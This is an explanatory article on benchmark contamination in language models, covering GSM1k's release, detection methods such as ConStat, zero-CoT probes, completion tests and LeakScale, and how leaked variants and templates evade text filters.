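The team kept GSM1k private at first so that it would not leak into training data. To test closed models, the team had to send the questions to their developers' servers, so it also held back a few finished questions in case the rest leaked that way. It promised to publish everything once three open models of different lineages had reached 95%, or by a fixed date. The first version of the paper set that date at the end of 2025, and the team later moved it to June 2025.

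The questions are now public. Scale AI's *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes a test file that a team member uploaded in about March 2025. The upload was in time for either deadline, but its date doesn't establish when the page became public.

Scale AI also ran a public ranking of models on GSM1k until January 2025. People extracted the answers, so the scores are higher than the paper's automatically graded ones. According to Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 96.6%, followed by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 95.7% and Llama 3.1 405B with 95.6%. Mistral Large 2 reached 93.9%, up from 87.5% for the first Mistral Large. By these scores, only one open model had passed 95%, so the condition for early release had not been met. The leaderboard has no matching GSM8K scores, so it can't show whether these models do worse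 on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

Researchers still use GSM1k to check newer models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models, which score up to 88.4% on GSM8K, do 2% to 7% worse on GSM1k, and suggests contamination as the reason. It also says that GSM1k cannot be in any existing training data, which was a reasonable assumption in 2024 but is no longer safe for models trained after the questions went online.

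## Checking that a drop comes from memorization

To check whether a model's drop on rewritten questions comes from memorization, researchers can compare it with other models' drops, make the model answer without writing out its reasoning, or ask it to complete a test question from the opening words. They can also train a model on test questions and measure how much its score rises.

### Comparing the gap with other models' gaps

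If the variants are harder than the originals, most models should lose accuracy on them. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses this to correct for differences in difficulty. It predicts a model's score on the originals from its score on a comparison set, then tests whether the actual score is higher than predicted.

They define contamination by its effect on the score, not by what the training data contains. A model M is δ-contaminated if

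S(M) − H(S_ref(M)) > δ

Here S is the model's score on the original benchmark, S_ref is its score on the comparison set, and H converts S_ref into the expected value of S. By this definition, training on the test questions does not make a model contaminated if the model improved just as much on new questions. Contamination can also occur when a developer releases whichever version scored best on the benchmark, even if the model never saw the questions.

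The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a set of reference models on both the original benchmark and the comparison set. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 models and added one that guesses at random.
2. Sort the two lists of scores separately and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the pairs. This curve is H.
4. Use the curve to predict the tested model's score on the originals, and subtract the prediction from its actual score.
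5. Repeat the calculation many times with reference models and questions drawn at random, to find out how easily chance could produce the difference.

Suppose four reference models have these scores:

| Rank | Variants | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 26% |
| Second | 40% | 47% |
| Third | 60% | 66% |
| Highest | 80% | 84% |

A new model scores 60% on the variants and 75% on the originals, a variant gap of 15 points. Based on the reference models, a model that scores 60% on the variants should score about 66% on the originals, so the variants' added difficulty accounts for six points and the other nine are unexplained. The correction can also widen the gap. In an illustrative example from Dekoninck and colleagues, the comparison set is easier than the benchmark. A model that scores 60% on the comparison set should score 37% on the benchmark, but it scores 72%. The plain gap is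 12 points, but the unexplained gap is 35.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on models they had contaminated themselves. They trained 70 copies of two small models on half of a benchmark, usually with the original wording but sometimes with paraphrases, and used the other half to measure the true effect. Nine training runs went wrong, leaving 61 models. ConStat detected 98% of these models when the comparison set was new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, and its estimates closely matched the true effects (r² = 0.94). The best competing method detected 71%, even though the researchers had tuned it on questions they knew to be clean. When the comparison set was reworded questions, ConStat missed the models that had trained on paraphrases.

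They also tested the reference models, leaving each one out of the reference set in turn. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 39.0%, about eight points more than its score on the new questions predicted, with a 95% lower bound of 4.5 points. None of the 20 models did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions. Three 7-billion-parameter models at the top of a public leaderboard scored about seven points higher than predicted on GSM8K. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection bias could explain this, since the leaderboard listed thousands of models and developers often choose settings by benchmark score. ConStat cannot distinguish selection bias from memorization.

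ConStat needs only scores, so it works on closed models, but the result depends on the reference models and the comparison set. If the reference models have also memorized the benchmark, their inflated scores become part of the baseline curve, which hides part of the effect. The comparison set can also disadvantage some models more than others. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, Phi-2 appeared to score 36 points too high on GSM8K. They attribute this mainly to the format, because their MathQA test required an immediate answer and Phi-2 does much better when it can write out its steps.

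Rewritten questions can have the same problem. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, for example, seem to hurt Phi-3.5-mini much more than Llama 3 8B. ConStat corrects for the difficulty that models with similar scores share, so a model that is unusually bad at arithmetic could still look contaminated.

### Removing the written reasoning

A strong model can solve most variants by working through them, so its score can drop only a little from the original questions to the variants. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore make the model answer immediately, without a chain of thought (CoT). They call this method the Zero-CoT Probe.

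A model that recalls a fraction m of the answers and can solve a fraction s of the other questions gains m(1 − s) in accuracy from recall. If it recalls 20% of the answers, it gains only 0.8 points when it solves 96% of the other questions, but 13.4 points when it answers without written reasoning and solves only 33% of them.

However, models can do some calculations without writing them down, so a correct immediate answer doesn't prove recall. One GSM8K question describes a 12-inch stack of six books with 80 pages to the inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book. The answer is 12 × 80 ÷ 6 = 160, which a good model might calculate directly. So Lan and colleagues also test a copy with a new story and new numbers, in which five notebooks make a 15-inch stack with 90 pages to the inch and the answer is 270. A model that calculates should do about equally well on both versions,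 but one that has memorized 160 should do better on the original.

The method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites each question with a different story and different numbers of about the same size, and adapts the solution. Two other models check the result, and the copy goes back for another attempt unless both accept it.
2. The tested model must give its final answer at once. With an open model, the researchers write the opening of the response themselves, up to the point where the answer belongs. With a closed model, they add an instruction to output only the answer.
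3. They compare the results on originals and copies. The simplest measure is accuracy. For open models, they also measure the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can reveal a preference for it even when the model outputs something else.
4. They turn the p-value of the difference into a confidence score between 0.5 and 1.

For p-values below about 0.37, the confidence score is B/(B + 1), where B = 1/(−e × p × ln p). A p-value of 0.05 gives B = 2.5 and a score of 0.71. The score is an upper bound on the probability of contamination, assuming that probability was 50% before the test.

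Lan and colleagues first tried the method on two mathematics models whose developers say they trained on the GSM8K and MATH training questions. GSM1k served as the clean comparison. These are accuracies without written reasoning:

| Model and questions | Originals | Reworded, same numbers | Copies with new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K training set | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH training set | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
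| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH training set | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1k | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1k | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |

Both models did much better on questions they had trained on than on the copies, and rewording removed only part of the advantage. They showed no clear difference on GSM1k. When Qwen2.5-Math could write out its reasoning on the GSM8K training questions, it scored 95.8% on the originals and 96.2% on the copies, so an ordinary comparison of scores would not have revealed the exposure.

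The copies do not seem to be much harder than the originals. Five students checked 100 copies from each benchmark and judged 99 of them correct and about 94% of them as difficult as the original. But a model might still be more likely to get the original answers right by chance, because competition answers tend to be neat numbers. Lan and colleagues controlled for this by training Qwen2.5-Math on paraphrases of half the questions in Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The method gave confidence scores near 1 for that half and between 0.55 and 0.64 for the other half, which had the same kind of answers.

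They then tested models on the GSM8K test questions and MATH-500:

| Model | GSM8K: originals, copies | MATH-500: originals, copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7%, 28.1% | 34.0%, 32.4% |
| Qwen3 | 27.7%, 27.1% | 29.4%, 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.7%, 53.0% | 38.0%, 32.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9%, 53.7% | 39.6%, 37.6% |

Lan and colleagues consider GPT-4o contaminated on both benchmarks. The evidence is stronger for MATH-500, where the confidence score of 0.984 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0008. The GSM8K score of 0.855 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015, which is less convincing because the table contains 24 tests. If recall explains the GSM8K difference, GPT-4o remembers about 6% of the answers (2.7/47). With written reasoning, its accuracy is already 95%, so recall would add only 0.3 points, which is consistent with its tiny gaps on GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k.

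For the two Qwen models, accuracy differs little between the originals and the copies, but the probabilities differ more. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math gave the first piece of the correct answer an average probability of 0.36 on the originals and 0.27 on the copies, and Qwen3 gave it 0.34 and 0.25. GPT-5.1 showed no clear sign of recall, but Lan and colleagues do not draw conclusions about its training data.

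This method prevents a model's written reasoning from hiding recall, and the copies control for its ability to calculate without writing out the steps. It works best with open models, where researchers can control the start of the response and read the probabilities. With closed models, it depends on the model following the instruction, which Lan and colleagues expect to become less reliable as developers train models to reason step by step. The method can also miss a model that has memorized a solution but not the answer, since the model must write out the solution to reach the answer.

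### Asking the model to complete the question

Wu and colleagues' completion test, in which a model has to continue a truncated test question, doesn't require any variants. A model that reproduces the rest word for word has probably seen the question, however good or bad it is at mathematics. Besides MATH-500, Wu and colleagues ran the test on several other benchmarks. These are the shares of questions that models completed exactly from the first 60%:

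| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Comparing the two AIME years is especially useful because the questions come from the same contest. The Qwen models completed some of the 2024 questions but none of the 2025 questions, which came out after the models' release. Age alone doesn't explain the results, since the models completed almost none of Minerva Math, which dates from 2022.

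How often a model completes a question exactly depends on how much of it the model is given. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 question, Llama 3.1 8B completed 17.8% of the questions exactly, probably because the last few words are often easy to predict. Given only the first 40%, it completed 0.6%, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2%.

Wu and colleagues also counted how often a model answered correctly after seeing only part of the question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did far better than the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but this comparison exaggerates the difference, because the Llama model answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly even when it saw the whole question. Llama's instruct version, a better comparison, correctly answered 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the incomplete ones, so a model can sometimes fill in or guess what is missing. Qwen's 53.6% on the incomplete questions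 is still far higher, but some of its correct answers may not come from memory.

Further training can hide evidence of memorization. Given the first 60% of the text, the base version of Qwen3 14B completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions, while the version trained to follow instructions completed only 7.4%. On AMC, the rate fell from 48.2% to zero. The second model was trained from the first, so it had presumably seen the same questions. A low completion rate from a model that has had further training is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that most detection results were lower after reinforcement learning than before it.

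The test can also miss paraphrased exposure, since training on a paraphrase doesn't teach a model the original wording. Lan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Math to complete MATH questions given the first 40% of each, and took the best of 16 attempts. The overlap with the true text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 for the original wording and 0.27 for paraphrases.

A related check uses the probability a model gives to a question's text. Zhang and colleagues compared these probabilities with the gaps on GSM1k. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) used a version called CoDeC, which places other questions from the same benchmark before a test item and measures whether they make the item's text more or less likely. Similar examples normally help a model predict text it has not seen, so under CoDeC a drop in probability counts as a sign that the model had memorized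 the item.

CoDeC flagged 45.9% of MATH items and 28.2% of GSM8K items for Qwen3 4B. It flagged 14.9% and 1.3% for Pythia 1.4B, an older model whose training data predates both benchmarks. The method can therefore flag many MATH items in a model that never trained on the benchmark, although some of those problems were already on the web.

Senatorov and colleagues also made a version of GSM8K that redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so that the old answers are wrong. CoDeC flagged none of its items for any model. But this version keeps the original word problems, which the models could still have memorized. Each prompt also contains unusual definitions of the four operations, so seeing other examples would help any model predict the text. This help, rather than a lack of memorization, may explain why CoDeC flagged nothing.

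### A clean arithmetic test

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and normally receives a reward for each correct one, which makes similar solutions more likely in future. Wu and colleagues began their study because other researchers had found that this training improved Qwen2.5 models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Llama models did not improve with such rewards.

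Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Qwen might have memorized the test, so that almost any further training led it to produce the memorized answers, or it might be so good at mathematics that even poor training helped. To distinguish between these, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems Qwen could not have seen. The problems, called RandomCalculation, combine whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes in up to 20 steps.

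They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and separately on 700 ten-step problems. The answers often have many decimal places, so they gave partial credit for being close:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.) If the correct answer is 50 and the model answers 50.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.004 = 0.796.

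The model improved steadily with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical ability.

The experiment supports that explanation but doesn't rule out the other one. RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500, but it also has no word problems, geometry or algebra, its answers are long decimals, and its rewards give partial credit. Random rewards might help a model use skills it already has on competition problems without making its long arithmetic more accurate. MATH-500 problems with changed numbers would be a closer comparison.

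Format also explains much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning. The model scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the standard chat format, but 72.2% without it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning largely brought the model back to the higher score. They take this as a sign of recall, but a model that was never trained on the chat format could recover in the same way without having memorized anything.

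They also propose a mechanism for the gains. The training method limits how far a single update can change the probability of each word fragment. In their example, the limit is 20% above or below the old value. If a fragment starts at 0.85, its upper limit is 1.02, and since a probability can't exceed 1, the limit never stops it from rising. A fragment that starts at 0.5 has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already gives a very high probability. On MATH-500, this could be a memorized solution, but it could also be a step that a capable model rates as very likely without having memorized it.

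### Exposing models to test items on purpose

Completion tests can show that a model has seen a question, but not how much this raised its score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures the effect directly by controlling which questions a model sees.

LeakScale uses 2,048 new programming tasks, half in SQLite's database language and half in Python. Each has four possible answers, and a secret assignment determines which one is correct. For example, a task might be to find all records whose value is at least some threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the possible thresholds. Nothing in the task indicates which one to choose, so a model that hasn't seen the assignment can only guess.

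Singh trained two adapters for each model and language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior without altering the original model. Singh trained Adapter A on the assignments for half of the tasks and Adapter B on those for the other half, then tested both on all the tasks. Each task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't. Both adapters had the same questions and equal amounts of training, so neither easier questions nor training in general can explain the difference between the scores.

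The experiment used Mistral 7B and the larger Gemma 4 31B. Each task had two variants, a paraphrase and a version with the tables, columns or data fields renamed.

| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Effect in points | Effect on paraphrase | Effect on renamed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQLite | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
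| Gemma 4 31B, SQLite | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

None of the 95% confidence intervals for these effects includes zero. Exposure raised scores on the paraphrases almost exactly as much as on the original tasks, and it raised scores on the renamed versions about two thirds as much. A researcher who had used the paraphrases to look for contamination would have found a variant gap close to zero in all four cases.

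Both LeakScale variants, however, keep the original task's identifying key and correct answer. They correspond to reworded questions, not questions with new numbers, so LeakScale doesn't measure how exposure affects variants with different answers. Gulati and colleagues' experiment with Putnam problems comes closer to measuring this, because some of their variants changed a constant. Training on the original problems raised overall accuracy on the variants.

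The effects are surprisingly small, given that each adapter was trained on every assignment in its half 64 times, in two formats. By the formula m(1 − s), with s at 25%, the models recalled only about 4% to 14% of the answers. The settings may explain part of this, because Singh applied the adapters at scales between 0.28 and 0.44, apparently a fraction of their full strength, and chose the answers with some randomness. With other settings the effects could be much larger. In the ConStat study, one pass of training Llama 2 7B on GSM8K test questions raised its score by about 8 points, and the longer default training raised it by 79.

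Singh acknowledges that the results show the effect of deliberately training a finished model, not the effect of test questions scattered through web text. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because each half of the tasks had only one adapter per model and language. Gemma gained over three times as much as Mistral on SQLite but less on Python, so no single correction would work for every contaminated score.

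### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Explanation it excludes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConStat | Scores for the tested model and many reference models | Variants that are harder for all models | Cannot separate memorization from other tuning to the benchmark |
| Zero-CoT Probe | Control over the response format, and probabilities if possible | Written reasoning that hides recall, or silent calculation | Can miss memorized solutions that the model has to write out |
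| Question completion | The model's text output, preferably from the base version | Harder variants, since it uses none | Misses paraphrased exposure and does not measure the effect on the score |
| LeakScale | The ability to train the model | Differences between exposed and unexposed questions | Does not reveal whether an existing model has seen a benchmark |

ConStat is the easiest of these to add to an ordinary study of rewritten questions, because such a study already has scores from many models. Researchers can also check, without collecting more data, whether wrong answers on the variants match the original answers. The completion test needs only the original questions, so it is an easy next step when the base model is available.

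The methods can also give different results for the same model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions, but when Lan and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math answer without reasoning, it scored only 1.6 points higher on the originals than on the copies. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and with 500 questions the true difference could be several points larger. But both results would make sense if the model mostly stored the solutions as text and reaches the answers by writing them out. That would also fit its results on AMC problems. It completed 42% of those questions, and when it could write out its steps, its score fell 14 points after Yao and colleagues changed the numbers.

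## Whether templates and variants can themselves be contaminated

Researchers rewrite benchmark questions because the originals may be in a model's training data. But they usually publish the rewritten questions too, and sometimes the templates used to generate them, so these can also enter training data. A model trained on enough of them may score as well on the variants as on the originals. There is then no gap between the two scores to reveal the contamination.

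### Leaked variants, templates and code

The harm depends on what leaks. If individual variants leak, a model can memorize their answers. A model that had memorized the answers to all 5,000 published GSM-Symbolic questions would score 100% on them. Anyone with the templates can easily fix this by filling in new numbers, which makes most of the memorized answers wrong.

Template contamination is harder to fix. It occurs when a model trains on many instances of one template, so that new instances are familiar. The model can then learn the rule that gives the answer. For Sophie's toys, the rule is the total minus the three known counts, and it works for all 100 million versions of the question. If the answer is a weighted sum of the four numbers in the text, four instances are normally enough to calculate the weights, and GSM-Symbolic provides 50. A language model doesn't learn by solving equations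 and would probably need more than four examples, but the published instances contain more than enough information to determine the rule.

A model that had learned the rules of all 100 templates could pass all 5,000 instances and still fail a 101st template. If a model has learned the rules of 80 of the 100 templates and solves half of all other questions, its accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 90% on both the originals and the variants, so the variant gap is zero. On new templates it scores 50%, and no change of names and numbers in the existing templates would reveal this 40-point difference.

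If the generating code leaks, a model can be trained on the rule itself, and a developer can produce unlimited practice questions with correct answers. Srivastava and colleagues derive each MATH() seed from the name of the month and the text of the original question, so anyone with the code could also generate a month's questions in advance. A secret random seed would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning the rules.

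### Why filters miss leaked variants

Developers often look for test questions in their training data by searching for long runs of matching text. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-3's developers counted 13 matching words as contamination, and GPT-4's counted 50 matching characters.

Suppose a variant of the question about Janet's ducks changes Janet to Lucy and the numbers 16, three, four and $2 to 20, five, six and $3. The longest unchanged run is the 17 words from "per fresh duck egg" to the end of the question, so a filter that looks for 13-word matches would catch the variant.

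If Janet becomes Omar instead, "she" changes to "he" and "her" to "his," which breaks up the matching text. The longest unchanged runs have only nine words, such as "sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily for," so the 13-word filter misses the question. That run has 52 characters with spaces but only 43 letters, so a 50-character filter catches the question only if it counts spaces.

The questions about Emil and Diane, which are both in GSM8K, have even less text in common. Their longest shared run is the eight words "What is the sum of the ages of." Lowering the threshold to eight would catch this pair but also flag many unrelated questions that use the same stock phrase. Yang and colleagues give an example of a false match in which two different algebra questions have the same list of answer options.

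They also tested several filters on pairs of MMLU questions. Half the pairs were a question and its rewording, and half were unrelated questions. They measured each filter by its F1 score, which combines the share of true matches it finds with the share of its reported matches that are correct. A 10-word filter scored 0 on the rewordings, which was almost inevitable because their procedure has the language model reword a question again whenever a filter still detects the match.

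Filters that compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, did better. One scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on the English rewordings but found almost none of the questions translated into Chinese. Yang and colleagues' own method uses embeddings to find the most similar training texts and then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is the same question. It scored at least 0.94 in both languages, but it costs much more to run than a text search.

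Spiesberger and colleagues tested filters on semantic duplicates found in Olmo 3's training data. No published filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates of competition programming problems, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. For the basic Python exercises in MBPP, all the filters together removed 0.6%. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which may have removed some of the easier matches before the search began.

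### Training on reworded test questions

The 2023 experiment in which Yang and colleagues raised Llama 2 13B's GSM8K score to 95.3% was one of several. They trained other models on reworded versions of other benchmarks and tested them on the originals:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | After training on rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% |
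| Llama 2 13B, MMLU, translated into Chinese | 54.8% | 80.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |
| CodeLlama 13B, HumanEval, translated into C | 36.0% | 48.2% |

Training on a translation helped almost as much as training on an English rewording for MMLU, but much less for HumanEval. A multiple-choice answer is the same in any language, whereas a model trained on a C solution still has to convert it to Python to pass the test.

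Reworded test questions also turn up in real mathematics training sets. Yang and colleagues found that 769 of the 5,000 MATH test questions had matches in MathInstruct, a collection that draws partly on MATH. The MATH training questions contain only 79 such matches, so most of the 769 probably came from elsewhere.

All these rewordings kept the correct answer, so memorized answers could explain the gains. To study template contamination, researchers need to train on questions with new numbers. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) included some in *DVD*. They had GPT-4o rewrite problems from Omni-MATH and from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in many subjects. It changed the names, the setting, the numbers or the order of the text, and then checked the rewritten problems. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 on the variants alone.

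The paper reports that accuracy on the originals was significantly inflated but doesn't give the scores before and after training, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is also unclear whether the models learned answers or methods. In one original problem, five real numbers add up to 8, their squares add up to 16, and the task is to find the largest possible value of one of them, which is 16/5. The variant changes the totals to 10 and 20, which forces all five numbers to be 2. A model that trains on this variant can learn the method but not the original answer.

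The paper labels two other examples as having rewritten numbers, but only the format of the numbers changes. For instance, "16 students" becomes "sixteen participants," and the answer stays the same. If many variants are like this, the experiment is closer to Yang and colleagues' than its description suggests.

### Detecting variants from uneven answers

Liang and colleagues' main contribution is a way to detect this kind of training from a model's answers. It has three steps:

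1. The model answers the question 50 times, with some randomness.
2. For each answer, the researchers take the 20 word fragments to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. They add up the logarithms of these probabilities and divide by the length of the answer.
3. They calculate the variance of this figure over the 50 answers. A high variance counts as a sign of contamination.

They expect a model that has trained on a variant to follow the memorized solution in some attempts and wander off it in others. In the first case it gives fairly high probabilities to everything it writes, and in the second it does not. If it follows the memorized solution in a share π of its attempts, the total variance is

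average variance within each kind of attempt + π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average figures for the two kinds. Suppose these averages are −0.2 and −0.6, the variance within each kind is 0.01, and the model follows the memorized solution half the time. The total is 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.05, five times what it would be without the memorized solution.

If the model follows the memorized solution every time, π in the formula is 1 and the extra variance disappears. The method could therefore miss the questions that the model has memorized best.

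The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a contaminated question gets a higher score than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the Qwen models, the new method's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. A leading existing method reached 0.61 to 0.69 on Omni-MATH and fell below 0.5 on SuperGPQA. The existing method did slightly better in one comparison, for the 32-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH, although the paper says that the new method consistently outperforms the others.

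An AUC of about 0.74 is too low to judge whether an individual question is contaminated. If the scores of clean and contaminated questions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the clean questions would catch only a little over a third of the contaminated ones. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the variance depends on the length and format of the answers, so scores from different kinds of task aren't comparable without adjustment. The method is more promising for comparing large groups of questions.

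### How common duplicates are in real training data

The results above come from deliberate training, so they don't show how often variants leak by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues provide better evidence of that. They searched Olmo 3's data and found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP exercise and for 75.9% of the competition problems from the website CodeForces.

For each question, they used embeddings to find the 100 closest training texts in each of five datasets, then had a language model decide which were duplicates. They consider their figures lower bounds, because the model missed some true duplicates and they searched only part of the data. But false positives could matter more, because each question had up to 500 candidates and one wrong "yes" is enough for it to count as duplicated. If the model were wrong about only 0.3% of non-duplicates, independently each time, 78% of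 questions with no duplicate would appear to have one.

In a manual check of 190 pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked every pair the judge had accepted, which should have removed many of these mistakes. The figures for the single closest match are more reliable, because they give the judge far fewer chances to be wrong. By that measure, about 90% of MBPP exercises and 28% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate, and easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Duplicates are clearly common for basic programming exercises, but their frequency among harder problems is less certain.

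The frequency of duplicates varies greatly between benchmarks. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries in the data they searched. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions. The developers have since corrected this. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose only from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training, so it remained far from perfect even with exact copies in the data. Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions that the model finds itself, and Olmo 3 may have found few for the harder puzzles.

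### Whether the gains reach other questions

To find out what duplicates do to scores, Spiesberger and colleagues wrote new versions of half of each benchmark's questions and trained Olmo 3 on them. They then tested it on the originals of both halves and on a related benchmark:

| Benchmark | Before training | Half with duplicates | Held-out half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
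| MuSR, new stories with the same logic | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, new wording and solutions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, 67.0% |

Shallow generalization here means gains that reach the rest of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. Only MuSR clearly shows gains on the rest of the benchmark. ZebraLogic scores barely changed. Scores on the held-out half of MBPP rose 7.2 points, but the standard error was nearly five, so this could be chance. HumanEval scores rose even more, which suggests that the MBPP duplicates were useful programming practice.

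The evidence that the MuSR gains didn't carry over is also weak. On TrueDetective, a benchmark of detective stories to solve, Olmo 3 scores only slightly above the 24% expected from guessing, so it could get much better at murder mysteries without scoring higher. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend choosing a related benchmark on which the model does much better than chance.

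The MuSR result looks very much like template contamination. A program builds a logic tree for each mystery, with branches for means, motive and opportunity, and a language model turns the tree into a story with two suspects. A model can learn how the trees work from half of the stories and apply this to the other half. Holding out questions doesn't protect a benchmark if the held-out questions come from the same generator.

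As a control, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the real texts with embeddings closest to those of the MuSR questions, excluding duplicates. Accuracy hardly changed, and they conclude that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains. But even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 is identical, so they may not have been very similar to the MuSR mysteries.

In another experiment with a smaller dose, the researchers mixed 500 MuSR duplicates into 9,500 ordinary training examples and trained one Olmo model and two Qwen models on the mixture. On the held-out half, these models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than clean copies trained only on ordinary examples. Part of the Olmo model's advantage arose because its clean copy's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the second half of training.

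Spiesberger and colleagues describe this dose as realistic. They had estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP exercise, and they used the same rate for each mystery. But an exercise such as flattening a list is likely to have more duplicates than a particular murder mystery, because thousands of programmers write about it. The duplicates also made up 5% of the training examples, a large share for a single benchmark. The experiment shows what would happen if MuSR duplicates were as common as MBPP duplicates, which they weren't in the data the researchers searched.

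### Practice on some templates, tests on others

Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions generated from 50 templates in GSM-P1, the version of GSM-Symbolic with one added clause, and tested it on other templates. Its score rose slightly on GSM-P1 and fell on GSM-P2, which has two added clauses.

They take this as a sign that more training data won't improve how language models reason. That is a lot to conclude from one model and 50 templates. All instances of a template have the same solution, so Phi-3.5 saw about 50 kinds of solution, 200 times each. The small Llama model that trained on the more varied GSM-DC problems did learn to ignore distractors in new ones, so the variety of the training questions may matter more than their number. Phi-3.5 may also have done worse on GSM-P2 because training on so many questions with one added clause taught it to expect solutions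 of that length.

Training on 200 instances of each of 50 templates only slightly improved performance on other templates of the same kind. If a model improved greatly on GSM-P1 after ordinary training, practice on similar templates would therefore be an unlikely reason, and it would be worth checking whether the test templates had leaked into the training data.

But Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't train a model on the test templates, so their experiment doesn't measure how much such a leak would raise a score. Researchers could measure this by applying LeakScale's design to templates. They would train one copy of a model on instances of half the templates and another copy on instances of the other half, then test both copies on new instances of all the templates.

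### When training on variants is fair

Most training on variants comes from ordinary efforts to produce more training data, not from attempts to cheat. Developers have language models rephrase existing text on a large scale. Olmo 3's data contains relatively little rephrased text, so Spiesberger and colleagues expect duplicates to be more common in the training data of closed models. Programs that generate problems are also convenient for reinforcement learning, because they can produce any number of questions and check the answers automatically.

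Such training can make a model more useful. Someone who wants help with payroll calculations benefits if the model has practised on thousands of generated payslips, whether or not it can handle unfamiliar kinds of problems. Spiesberger and colleagues raise the objection to their own study that a test of unfamiliar tasks may not matter much if developers aim to cover all common tasks in training. They reply that covering many tasks may still not be equivalent to handling new ones, and that developers who take this approach should say openly that their scores are for familiar tasks.

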